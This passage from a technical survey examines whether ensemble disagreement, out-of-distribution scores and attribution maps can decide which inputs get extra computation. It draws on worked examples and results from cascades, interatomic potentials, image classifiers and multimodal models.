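where γ is the cost of one small model divided by that of the large one. The parameter ρ is 0 if the small models run one after another and 1 if they run in parallel at no extra cost. Suppose three models run in sequence and the system escalates 30% of inputs. If each small model costs a fiftieth of the large one, the total is 0.06 + 0.30, or 0.36. At a fifth of the cost the total is 0.90, and at half it is 1.80, so the cascade costs nearly twice as much as using the large model alone.

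In tests that assumed running models in parallel was free, the cascade was usually one to two percentage points more accurate than the best single models and a confidence-based cascade. The researchers also built cascades from commercial language-model services, with three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters in the first tier and one 405-billion-parameter model in the last. These matched the accuracy of earlier language-model cascades for between a twenty-fifth and a half of the price. All the tasks had short answers because the system has to detect when two answers are the same.

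These results do not isolate the value of disagreement as a signal. A majority vote is often more accurate than a single member, so the first tier would improve even if the gate escalated inputs at random. Kolawole and colleagues credit both the vote and the disagreement signal. Comparing several gates with the same vote would separate the two effects.

Counting votes also discards the difference between inputs A and B. On A, one member may give the two classes probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and another 0.49 and 0.51. Each casts a full vote for a different class, so the vote can split exactly as it does on B. Kolawole and colleagues expect agreement to help in the three situations, including label noise, where Jitkrittum and colleagues found that confidence fails. This seems doubtful for label noise, because small models will often disagree about classes on which no model can beat chance.

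### Further members near the threshold

The extra computation can also come from the ensemble's own members, with the system running one member on every input and adding others only where they might change the decision. Earlier cascades of this kind ran the next member whenever confidence fell below a threshold. *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (Xia and Bouganis, 2023) changed this rule for systems that either accept or reject an answer.

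Suppose the system accepts a classification only if the average confidence is at least 0.8. If the first member's highest class probability is 0.3, a second member can raise the average to 0.65 at most, so the system will reject the answer whether or not the second member runs. If the first confidence is 0.99, the system will usually accept, because the second member would have to give the same class less than 0.61 to bring the average below 0.8. At 0.75, the second member can change the decision, since a second value of 0.95 raises the average to 0.85. Xia and Bouganis therefore ran the second member only on inputs from 10 percentiles below the threshold to 10 above. That is a fifth of the inputs, so the average computation is 1.2 times that of one network.

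They measured the share of ImageNet photographs for which the system could accept its answer with an error rate of 5% among accepted answers. For ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, this was 54.2% with one network, 57.5% with two and 57.0% with the windowed cascade. The cascade got most of the second network's benefit with a fifth of its computation. On a graphics processor, it handled 687 images per second, compared with 826 for one network and 439 for two.

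The saving applies only near the chosen threshold. At other thresholds, the results move back toward those of a single network. Accuracy over all photographs also improves less than under the older rule, because the system spends no extra computation on the least confident answers, on the assumption that it will reject them. If rejected inputs go to a larger model, the window determines which inputs reach that model, and the second member's computation improves that selection.

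The system does not use disagreement to choose the window, because it has only the first member's output at that point. Ensembles in general have this limit as selection signals, since the system must run at least two members before it can measure disagreement.

The window is also sensitive to distribution shift. When Xia and Bouganis mixed in an equal number of photographs from classes outside the training set, the cascade slowed in some tests, probably because more of the new photographs fell inside the window. Recomputing the percentiles on the mixed inputs, which requires no labels, restored the saving.

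### Ensembles that share weights

Training and storing several copies of a model with billions of parameters is often impractical, so researchers have looked for ensembles whose members share most of their weights. Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, start from one pretrained network and factor each weight matrix as

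W = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of U and V are directions, and the diagonal matrix Σ contains the singular values, which set how strongly each direction contributes. All members share the same fixed U and V. Each member has its own copy of Σ, which starts with random changes of about 1% and is then trained. Each member also has its own bias terms and final classification layer. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries but only 768 singular values, so an extra member needs little storage.

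With eight members based on BERT, a small language model, the method added 1% to the parameters, compared with 700% for a deep ensemble. Each member still needs a full pass, so one input takes about 175 billion operations, the same as a deep ensemble, instead of 22 billion for a single pass. The method helps when memory is the limit, but the eight passes reduce how much computation a gate can save.

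The members disagree more on unfamiliar images. Turkoglu and colleagues trained an ensemble on CIFAR-100 and measured its mutual information on that dataset and on CIFAR-10, which has different classes. The average was 3.4 times higher on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.2 times for a deep ensemble. But the absolute values were much lower than the deep ensemble's, so a threshold set for one kind of ensemble would not work for the other.

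Other ways of sharing weights have lost more diversity. BatchEnsemble rescales a shared weight matrix slightly differently for each member, and Gillis and Trappenberg report that its members computed nearly identical functions. Snapshot ensembles save copies of one network at several points in a single training run, and these copies usually stay in the same low-loss region.

Monte Carlo dropout did poorly in most of Turkoglu and colleagues' tests on pretrained networks. Its accuracy was 76.6% on a set of flower photographs, compared with 86.3% for an ordinary single network, and 84.9% on a sentiment task, compared with 92.5%. In these settings, replacing a gate's first pass with dropout passes would leave more errors for the extra computation to correct.

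Shallow ensembles reduce the arithmetic by running one large network once and attaching several small output networks, or heads, to its internal features. The heads differ only in how they turn those features into a prediction. If the large network gives two different molecules the same features, each head makes the same prediction for both. The disagreement among heads is then also the same for both molecules, so it cannot reveal that one of the predictions is wrong.

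### Errors that the members share

Even fully separate networks can make the same mistake. Suppose member m predicts a quantity whose true value is y(x), and write its prediction as

f_m(x) = y(x) + b(x) + e_m(x).

Here b(x) is the error that all members share, and e_m(x) is the part that varies from one training run to another, with mean zero and variance v(x). The spread of the predictions estimates v(x) but contains no information about b(x). The expected squared error is b² + v for a single member and, if the e_m are independent, b² + v/M for the average of M members. Averaging therefore removes most of the error that disagreement can detect, v, and leaves b² unchanged.

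For example, suppose an ensemble of four makes predictions for two molecules. For the first, b = 0 and v = 4, so the standard deviation across members is about 2 and the expected squared error of the average is 1. For the second, b = 3 and v = 0.25, so the standard deviation is about 0.5 and the expected squared error is just over 9. The gate escalates the first molecule, although the second has about nine times the expected squared error. Adding members would not help, because it only makes the estimate of v more precise.

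Ensemble members share errors when they all lack the same training examples, learn from the same wrong labels, or have an architecture that cannot represent the right answer. For example, a network that excludes atoms beyond a certain distance misses long-range forces whatever its starting weights. Using models from different developers, as Kolawole and colleagues did with language models, may reduce shared errors, but these models are often trained on much of the same text.

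Bootstrapping, which trains each ensemble member on a random sample of the original examples with repeats allowed, can also produce less variety than it seems to. If many examples are successive frames of one simulation, the samples are nearly the same, and the members agree too closely.

### What happens outside the training data

Chemistry is a good test of these ideas because reference answers can be computed, though slowly. A machine-learned interatomic potential predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them from their positions. It is a surrogate for density functional theory (DFT), a much slower quantum-mechanical calculation. When DFT is both the reference and the extra computation, ranking atomic configurations by the surrogate's error is the same as ranking them by how much the extra computation would improve the prediction.

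Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, trained potentials on several forms of carbon. They built four ensembles of 100 models, one each from bootstrapping, dropout, random starting weights and snapshots. On held-out structures similar to the training data, disagreement correlated most strongly with error in the bootstrap ensemble, followed by the dropout ensemble. The bootstrap ensemble was still overconfident, especially about forces, probably because many of its training structures came from the same simulations. The snapshot and random-start ensembles performed almost identically, although the snapshots needed only one training run.

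The researchers then stretched and compressed the crystals by up to 10% and compared the predicted energies with DFT. For diamond, most DFT values were more than one standard deviation from the ensemble's average. As the structures moved away from the training data, disagreement at first rose more slowly than the error, then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. All four ensembles showed this behavior. For graphene and graphite, it appeared only when they extended the stretching and compression to 20%. SchNet, a different type of network, also gave overconfident predictions, and in some cases its disagreement levelled off.

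If disagreement levels off well above its usual value on distant structures, a fixed threshold can still catch them, but the gate cannot rank them by error. If disagreement instead falls back toward the values seen on familiar structures, the gate accepts some of the worst predictions, and a threshold low enough to catch them would also escalate many structures that the potential predicts well.

Kurniawan and colleagues could not fully explain the fall. One possible cause was their network's activation function, whose output levels off for large inputs, which might make different members produce similar values far from the data. But its output also levelled off for familiar structures. Raising the dropout rate widened the spread and made the ensemble less overconfident, but at 80% the network could no longer learn the shape of the energy curve.

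### A weak signal on 3.76 million molecules

Extreme compression is an unusual test, so evidence from ordinary held-out molecules matters more for many uses. In *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026) trained four copies of the AIMNet2 potential on the same 20 million DFT calculations and tested them on 3.76 million other molecules. They divided the standard deviation of the four predicted energies by the square root of the number of atoms to reduce the effect of molecule size. This scaled standard deviation had a rank correlation of 0.229 with the actual error.

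The study compared the ensemble with PROBE, a small classifier that takes the internal features of a single AIMNet2 network and outputs the probability that the network's error exceeds 1.64 kcal/mol, the median error on the training molecules. PROBE learned from the errors on those same molecules, so it required no DFT calculations beyond those used for the potential. It adds less than 1% to the computation of one AIMNet2 run, while the ensemble needs four runs.

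Of the test molecules, 60% had errors below 1.64 kcal/mol and counted as reliable. PROBE labelled 71.6% of the molecules correctly. The ensemble labelled 57.6% correctly, less than the 60% from calling every molecule reliable.

That last comparison is biased against the ensemble. Mehdi and colleagues split the molecules at the median disagreement, which labeled half of them unreliable when only 40% were. With this split, a perfect ranking would reach 90% accuracy and a random one 50%. A threshold high enough to flag no molecules would have matched the 60% baseline. The published accuracies and PROBE's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of unreliable molecules caught, are enough to calculate a fairer comparison.

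| Rule | Molecules flagged | Unreliable among those flagged | Share of all unreliable molecules caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0% | – | 0% | 60% |
| Random half | 50% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Ensemble, cut at its median | 50% | 48% | 60% | 57.6% |
| Perfect ranking, same cut | 50% | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| PROBE | 37% | 66% | 61% | 71.6% |

The ensemble was somewhat informative, since 48% of the molecules it flagged were unreliable, compared with 40% in a random selection. But PROBE caught about the same number of unreliable molecules while flagging a quarter fewer, so its advantage does not depend on the median cut. PROBE was also far more accurate when it was most confident. It gave one of its two labels a probability of at least 0.9 on 24% of molecules, and 93.2% of those labels were right. The average error was 0.71 kcal/mol for the molecules it called reliable and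 10.22 for those it called unreliable.

Like any predictor fitted to labelled errors, PROBE depends on new inputs resembling its training examples. Mehdi and colleagues expect it to perform worse on chemical environments absent from the training data, and they leave testing it on unfamiliar elements to future work.

### Where ensembles do well

Ensemble disagreement tracks error better in other potentials. In *Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification*, Shuang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained six-member ensembles on tungsten crystals with simple defects and tested them on more complex defects. They measured disagreement as the largest deviation among the members' predictions. Disagreement about forces closely tracked force errors, while disagreement about energy was a weaker signal. Both correlations grew stronger on the test structures as the potentials became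 more accurate. This fits the split between shared and varying error, because a more flexible model leaves less shared error than one that is too simple.

With the most accurate potentials, a threshold on force disagreement missed about 16% of the test structures, and a threshold on energy disagreement missed about a third. The share of structures the ensemble flagged became stable only with at least ten members, twice the usual number. A gate that relies on the threshold therefore takes more computation than one that needs only a rough ranking.

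In another test, disagreement still correlated strongly with error, but the gate failed almost completely. Shuang and colleagues trained the ensemble on 30 slightly deformed crystals and 30 small spheres of tungsten, then tested it on defects that appeared in neither group. All the test structures were new, but the gate flagged only 0.076% of them. The spheres have many surface atoms, which are hard to predict, and the disagreement on them pushed the threshold too high for everything else. A gate that escalated the tenth of structures with the most disagreement would have avoided this failure, because disagreement still ranked the structures well.

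That strong correlation also needs some caution because the test errors formed two groups, one near 0.0001 eV/Å (a unit of force) and one near 0.1. On such data, a signal can reach a high rank correlation by separating the easy group from the hard one, without ordering the structures inside either group. The difference in error ranges and the use of forces instead of energies probably explain part of the gap between these results and the 0.229 on AIMNet2.

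Results for shallow ensembles depend even more on the test data. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026) attached small heads to two large potentials for materials. On structures similar to the training data, the rank correlation between the heads' disagreement and the error was 0.41 to 0.64. They then tested seven datasets of molecules binding to surfaces, without using reference energies from those datasets to adjust the signal. With one potential and the smaller training set, the correlation was negative on four of the seven, so a gate would have done worse than random choice there. With a potential and heads trained on more varied data, it was negative on only one.

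Kurniawan and colleagues cite two broader comparisons that also give no simple ranking of methods. In a 2023 study, Tan and colleagues compared ensembles with several signals from single networks and found that no method was best in every setting. Carrete and colleagues found that elaborate ensembles did not consistently identify difficult structures better than simple ones.

A developer can check which case applies by running the reference calculation on a random sample of inputs and comparing the model's errors with the disagreement. The sample has to include the kinds of input the system will receive in use, since disagreement that predicts error well on familiar structures can fail on structures far from the training data. For these unfamiliar structures, Kurniawan and colleagues suggest also measuring how far an input is from the training data.

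## Do novelty and out-of-distribution scores pick the right inputs?

When an input is far from the training data, the members of an ensemble can agree on a wrong answer, as the carbon potentials did on stretched crystals. A gate can instead use an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, which is meant to measure directly how unlike the training data an input is and usually needs only one run of the network. Researchers developed most of these scores to detect unfamiliar inputs, which are not always the inputs that the model gets wrong or that more computation would help.

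### Three scores

Just before its output layer, a classifier turns each input into a list of numbers called a feature vector, z. The Mahalanobis score measures how far z lies from the average of each class, relative to how much the training data vary. The developer calculates the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The squared distance to class c is

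d_c²(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

and the score is the smallest of these distances over all classes.

Suppose a single class has its mean at (0, 0) and two uncorrelated features with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. Point P at (4, 0) is 4 units from the mean, and point Q at (0, 1.5) is 1.5 units away. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4²/3² ≈ 1.8 for P and 1.5²/0.5² = 9 for Q. Q is closer to the mean in ordinary distance but more novel, because it is three standard deviations away in a direction where the training data vary little.

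The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from z to its k-th nearest training example,

r_k(z) = ‖z − z_(k)‖.

The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of a class. If a class forms two separate clusters, its mean may fall in the empty space between them. An input there would get a low Mahalanobis score but a high nearest-neighbour score. However, the nearest-neighbour method has to store the training features and search them for every input.

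The energy score uses only the logits, f_c(x):

E(x) = −T log Σ_c exp(f_c(x)/T),

where T is a constant, often 1, and a higher energy means a more novel input. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give an energy of −2.41, while logits of 10, 9 and 8 give −10.41. The softmax probabilities are the same in both cases, because softmax discards the overall level of the logits and the energy score keeps it.

That level indicates familiarity only in some models. *CURE-OOD* (2026) tested scores of this kind on networks that predict patients' survival from medical scans. In these networks, a larger output means a higher risk. Scans made with different settings tended to receive higher predicted risks, so the scores could rank them as more familiar than ordinary scans.

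The best score for detecting novelty depends on the network. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 and tested it on house numbers, 50 classes from CIFAR-100 and random noise. The average AUROC for telling these from CIFAR-10 images was 0.679 for Mahalanobis distance, 0.880 for energy and 0.897 for nearest neighbours, compared with 0.867 for softmax confidence. Ray then took features from two layers, rescaled them to length 1, and fed their Mahalanobis distance and two other signals into a small scoring network, which raised the average to 0.948. The better features don't account for all of that gain, because the new classifier was also more accurate (93% against 87%) and the scoring network had trained on other examples of house numbers and noise. Müller and Hein, in *Mahalanobis++*, likewise found that the Mahalanobis score's performance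 varies greatly between ImageNet models, and that rescaling the features to length 1 reduces this variation.

### Unusual, wrong, or worth more computation

A model can answer an unusual input correctly and a familiar one wrongly, and more computation doesn't always fix a wrong answer.

| Input | Unusual? | First answer | Would more computation help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear digit in a color absent from training | Yes | Right | No |
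| A scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9 | No | Often wrong | Not with a larger network and the same image |
| An airplane shown to a cat–dog classifier | Yes | Wrong | Not with a larger cat–dog classifier |
| A new type of molecule given to a surrogate | Yes | Probably wrong | Yes, with an exact solver |
| A long multiplication given to a language model | No | Probably wrong | Yes, with step-by-step working |

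The airplane example comes from Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They distinguish covariate shift, which changes an input's appearance but not its label, from semantic shift, which introduces new classes. A larger model may handle covariate shift better than the small one. But when an input belongs to a new class, the model has "no hope of reaching a correct label", and neither does a larger model with the same list of classes. Extra computation then helps only if it can produce an answer outside that list.

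An OOD score may not distinguish images of unknown classes from unusual images that a larger model would classify correctly. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared several scores on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Each kind of unfamiliar input received clearly different scores from the familiar images, but the scores for different kinds overlapped heavily. A gate that uses only the score could therefore spend as much computation on images of unknown classes as on those the larger model would get right.

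A detector that identifies novel inputs perfectly can still be poor at identifying errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs are novel, and the model errs on 30% of those and 8% of the rest. That makes 30 errors on novel inputs and 72 on familiar ones. Escalating the 100 novel inputs catches 30 of the 102 errors, about three times as many as escalating 100 inputs at random. The detector's AUROC is 1 for novelty but 0.61 for errors.

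### What a classifier does not need to learn

Li and colleagues argue that a classifier trained only on known classes may lack the information needed to recognize anything else. It learns features that tell the known classes apart, and a new kind of object may not differ from the known ones in those features. Feature-based scores measure whether an input's features are atypical, and confidence-based scores measure whether the model is unsure which known class to choose, but neither measures whether the input came from a different source.

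A network trained on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks classified those three classes with 95% accuracy. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so its features for dogs were almost the same as for cats. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

Li and colleagues also trained an oracle, a linear classifier on the features of ImageNet classifiers. It learned from examples of both the familiar and the unfamiliar images, which an ordinary OOD score cannot do. On the harder datasets even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups, and they call its remaining error irreducible. That is a little too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might use the same features to find differences that a linear one misses.

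Even when the features contain the difference, irrelevant features can obscure it in a distance score. Li and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, and kept the number of directions that worked best for each unfamiliar dataset. This raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer cannot choose them in advance without knowing what kind of novelty to expect.

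Confidence scores have different weaknesses. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the network has low confidence in any one label even though the photographs resemble its training data. Confidence distinguished such photographs from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also often confident about pictures of striped textures, a category absent from their training data, and several confidence-based scores did no better than chance at detecting these pictures as unfamiliar.

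Across 14 models and three unfamiliar datasets, a softmax threshold that kept 95% of familiar images also kept 66.5% of unfamiliar ones. A random score would have kept 95% of both. Larger models trained on more varied data kept fewer unfamiliar images. The largest kept 45% to 56%, depending on the dataset, compared with 71% to 83% for the smallest ResNet.

Results were worse for a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, where the softmax threshold kept 96% of examples from SNLI, a dataset built from image captions. But SNLI has the same three labels as the training data, so the model can answer its questions correctly, and there may be little reason for a compute gate to escalate them. Similarly, low confidence on a photograph with several objects is a false alarm for novelty detection but may be a useful warning of an error.

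Li and colleagues also examined the usual remedies:

- Ensembles and other measures of epistemic uncertainty can get worse at detecting new classes as the training set grows. More photographs of known classes bring the members into agreement, even about objects that none of them has seen.
- Training a model to be uncertain about a set of outliers helped it detect most new classes, but lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes in changed conditions. In an adaptive system, this would create more errors for the extra computation to correct.
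- A generative model can estimate how probable an input is, but improbable does not mean novel. If half the training photographs show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of 10 breeds, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed. A model that learned those frequencies would rate every ordinary dog as more unusual than every cat.

An input can also be novel within a known class, such as an unfamiliar breed of dog given to a model that only has to answer "dog". *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested how well softmax confidence and energy detect such unseen subtypes. The AUROC was about 0.70 on three benchmarks and 0.56 on a fourth. Restricting the test to correctly classified inputs lowered the AUROC by at most 0.04, so the scores responded weakly to novelty itself and not only to errors.

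### A faulty benchmark and a remaining gap

A score can also look poor because the test is faulty. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found such a case by accident and presents it as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument. A detector for unfamiliar documents had an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance. The test used office memos as the novel class, but the model had trained on memos, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the model, the detector's AUROC rose to 0.911, and that of the plain Mahalanobis score rose from 0.555 to 0.937.

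The gap that Li and colleagues describe remained after the correction. Over 19 corrected tests, a linear classifier that had seen examples of the novel class separated it with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector limited to familiar data matched it. For memos, though, the gap was only from 0.937 to 0.985. A detector can be useful even with less information than that classifier, so their argument is strongest for new classes that closely resemble known ones.

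### Using distance to find errors

A score can detect novel inputs well but detect a model's failures poorly. In 2024, Anthony and Kamnitsas, in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, trained networks on breast ultrasound images without written annotations, then added images with annotations at test time. For one network, the Mahalanobis score detected the annotated images better than softmax confidence did (AUROC 0.77 against 0.56), but it was worse at detecting wrong diagnoses (0.53 against 0.66).

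A recent test on ordinary photographs also found that confidence ranks errors better than distance does. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that was wrong on about 7% of test images. Softmax confidence ranked the errors with an AUROC of 0.923, while distance to the mean of the predicted class reached 0.822. Combining confidence, entropy and distance gave 0.881, which is worse than confidence alone. However, Gogulapati fitted the combination on 1,000 images that contained only 76 errors, and used a simple distance that ignores correlations between features. The test also used a single trained network and no shifted images, where distance should help most.

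Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, explain why adding distance to softmax confidence often helps so little. Much of the variation in a classifier's features separates the classes, and softmax confidence already uses that information. When they used distance alone, distance to the predicted class had an AUROC 5.6 percentage points higher than distance to the whole training set. When they combined each distance with softmax confidence, the difference was only about 0.2 points.

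Their method, CANARY, therefore removes the 512 directions in which the features vary most and measures distance in what remains. It finds the 100th nearest neighbour among correctly classified training images of the predicted class, then converts both this distance and the softmax confidence into percentiles, s_r and s_m, where a high value suggests a correct answer. The combined score is

S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r,

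with the weight w chosen on labelled, unshifted images.

In 382 of 385 tests with shifted images, CANARY ranked errors at least as well as softmax confidence, and it was only very slightly worse in the other three. Many of the improvements were also small. For two versions of the same network, AUROC rose by 0.42 percentage points in the version with weaker softmax confidence and by 0.08 in the other. The largest gains were on naturally unusual images, such as photographs of objects in odd positions and drawings of familiar things.

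### Ambiguity and atypicality

*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two reasons for rejecting an input, ambiguity and novelty (or atypicality, in the paper's terms), in a method called DuFP. The method was developed for software testing, where people label a model's inputs in ranked order to find its mistakes early. A gate that escalates likely errors needs the same ranking.

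DuFP first estimates how densely each class's training examples surround the input:

f(z | c) = η / (V_d · r_c(z)^d).

Here r_c(z) is the radius of the smallest ball around z that contains a fixed fraction η of the training examples of class c, d is the number of features, and V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The ambiguity score is the estimated probability of the most likely other class divided by that of the predicted class, ĉ. The atypicality score is 1/f(z | ĉ).

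Suppose there are two features and two classes of equal size. One input is at distance 1 from its predicted class and 2 from the rival class, and another is at distances 4 and 8. Both have an ambiguity of (1/2)² = (4/8)² = 0.25, so a score that only compares the classes would rank them equally, even though the second input's atypicality is 4² = 16 times as high.

DuFP takes the logarithm of each score, rescales both from 0 to 1 over the test set, and adds them with weights of 0.8 for ambiguity and 0.2 for atypicality. A system that receives inputs one at a time would need to set the scale from earlier data.

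DuFP ranked errors best in 14 of 18 tests on images and text and second best in the other four, compared with up to 22 other methods. The measure was the average percentage of faults detected, which is about 50 for a random order and higher when errors come earlier. On CIFAR-10, it was 78.8 for DuFP and 77.1 for softmax confidence, which correspond to AUROCs of about 0.86 and 0.84. When half of the images came from adversarial attacks, which alter inputs to cause mistakes, DuFP scored 55.6, only moderately better than a random order, and softmax confidence scored 49.6, no better than random.

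Not all of this improvement comes from adding atypicality, because DuFP also measures ambiguity from training neighbours instead of softmax probabilities. Changing the weights gives a clearer comparison, in which a mixture usually worked better than either score alone and ambiguity provided most of the information. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the validation procedure set atypicality's weight to only 0.01.

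A gate can also keep the two scores separate and escalate an input if either one crosses its own threshold. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, found that using an OOD score alongside softmax confidence in this way helped notably when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, but only marginally when they were similar. One of their measures uses the best pair of thresholds for the test data, so adding a second score cannot make the result worse. A deployed gate has to fix both thresholds beforehand, so a second score could make its results worse.

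### New molecules and mixed neighbours

Drug discovery often requires predictions for molecules with a new scaffold, the core rings that other groups of atoms attach to. Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, examined whether a model's uncertainty identifies such molecules. They trained decision-tree models to predict either lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat compared with water) or whether a molecule crosses the blood–brain barrier. Every test molecule had a scaffold that occurred nowhere else in the data.

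For lipophilicity, the abstention score was the width of the predicted range. Conformal calibration adjusts such ranges to contain the true value at a chosen rate. It widened all of them equally, so it did not affect the ranking. For the barrier task, the score was essentially the variance among three models' predictions.

The researchers compared these scores with two properties of each test molecule, novelty and local label variance. Novelty was one minus the molecule's similarity to the closest training molecule. Local label variance was the variance of the known labels of the ten most similar training molecules. The table shows rank correlations averaged over 18 repetitions. Rows that hold a property fixed show partial correlations, which remove the part of the relation that the property can explain.

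| Rank correlation | Lipophilicity | Blood–brain barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Score and novelty | 0.184 | 0.158 |
| Score and label variance | 0.309 | 0.528 |
| Score and novelty, label variance held fixed | 0.067 | 0.047 |
| Score and label variance, novelty held fixed | 0.254 | 0.497 |
| Error and novelty | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Error and label variance | 0.156 | 0.263 |

In both tasks, the scores were more closely related to label variance than to novelty, and most of their relation to novelty disappeared when label variance was held fixed. This suited the barrier task, where errors also tracked label variance. On lipophilicity, errors were more closely related to novelty, so the scores gave novelty too little weight.

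Srivastava and Kassetty warn that novelty and label variance are correlated, because novel molecules have less similar neighbours, whose labels naturally vary more. On lipophilicity, the correlation was 0.426. Holding one fixed therefore cannot fully separate their effects. The study also used only one type of model and one way of splitting the molecules.

They then tried the scores as filters in a search for molecules with high lipophilicity. Choosing the 124 molecules with the highest predictions gave 61.5% true hits. When they first discarded the fifth of molecules with the widest ranges, the hit rate fell to 59.1%. When they instead discarded the most novel fifth, it was 60.7%, too close to 61.5% to show a difference. In 20 further tests with other settings, the novelty filter helped in three, all with small selections, and hurt in ten.

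These filters discarded molecules instead of sending them to a better predictor, so the test does not measure the gain from extra computation. That gain would depend on why similar molecules have different measured values. If the cause is laboratory error, a larger model has little to correct. If small changes in structure cause large changes in the property, a more detailed calculation might predict them, and molecules with high scores would then be worth the extra computation.

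## Can attribution maps show which part of an input needs more computation?

Novelty scores usually rank whole photographs, but choosing where to zoom in requires a score for each region. Attribution maps provide these scores by rating how much each part of an input influences the model's output. Researchers developed the maps to explain predictions, and some systems now use them to choose regions for extra computation.

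### Gradients, Grad-CAM and attention

The simplest map uses the gradient of the output with respect to the input. If y_c is the network's score for class c and x_i is the value of pixel i, the importance of the pixel is

M_i = |∂y_c/∂x_i|.

If raising a pixel's value by 0.01 would change the score by 0.03, the pixel's importance is 3. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, gives the importance of every pixel in one backward pass through the network.

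Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, produces a coarser map from a layer deep inside an image network. Such a layer contains many feature maps, and each one, Aᵏ, records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all Z positions to get one weight per feature map, then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

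α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y_c/∂Aᵏ_ij

L_ij = max(0, Σ_k α_k Aᵏ_ij).

Suppose there are two feature maps with four positions each, and their average gradients are 0.5 and −0.2.

| Position | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |

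The top left supports the class most strongly. The bottom left counts against it, but the map shows zero there, as it would for an empty background. Leaving out the evidence against the class is reasonable for explaining why the network chose it, but could be a mistake for choosing where to zoom, because evidence against a wrong answer may be what corrects it.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, offer a third kind of map. They divide an image into patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. When the network computes a new token, it draws information from patch j in proportion to an attention weight,

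a_j = exp(q · k_j/√d) / Σ_m exp(q · k_m/√d),

where q is a vector computed from the new token, k_j is a vector computed from the patch, and d is their length. The weights add up to one, so they form a map of the image. A transformer computes many such maps in parallel in every layer, and researchers have to select or average them. A large weight also doesn't guarantee influence, since later layers may ignore the information.

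### Influence is different from missing detail

An attribution map shows what influenced the output. The output need not be wrong because of those regions, and they need not be the ones where detail is missing. A small calculation separates these quantities. Let δ_i be the change in region i when the system replaces a coarse view with a finer one. For small changes, the class score changes by about

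Δy_c ≈ Σ_i (∂y_c/∂x_i) δ_i.

A gradient map shows how sensitive the score is to each part of the input, but not how much a finer view would change that part (δ). The score changes by about the gradient times δ. If a 
patch of clear sky has a gradient of 3 and a blurred sign has a gradient of 1, the map ranks the sky higher. But if a finer view leaves the sky unchanged and changes the sign by 2, the score changes by 0 for the sky and about 2 for the sign. Even the right δ would not show whether the extra computation improves the answer, because the score might move toward a wrong one.

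Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) found in *MLLMs Know Where to Look* that gradients were sometimes high in areas of constant color, such as blue skies, so they filtered the image for edges and removed the gradient wherever there were few edges. This filter roughly estimates where a closer view could add detail.

Photographs also have no reference that shows where an error is, unlike the simulated fields that Tong corrected patch by patch. Researchers therefore usually measure whether the map highlights an object that people have marked, or whether the answer improves after the system zooms in.

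### Cropping and answering again

Zhang and colleagues studied multimodal language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text. Many of these models shrink the image first. LLaVA-1.5, a small open model from 2023, reduces it to 336 × 336 pixels and divides it into 576 patches. Doubling the resolution would quadruple the number of patches and make the attention calculation about 16 times as large. The researchers instead added a close-up of one region, without any further training:

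1. They ran the model on the image and question as far as the first word of the answer, and computed a map of the image.
2. They slid square windows of several sizes over the map and found the position with the highest total for each size, then chose one of these windows.
3. They cropped the original image to that window and resized the crop to the model's input size.
4. They gave the model the original image, the crop and the question, and took its new answer.

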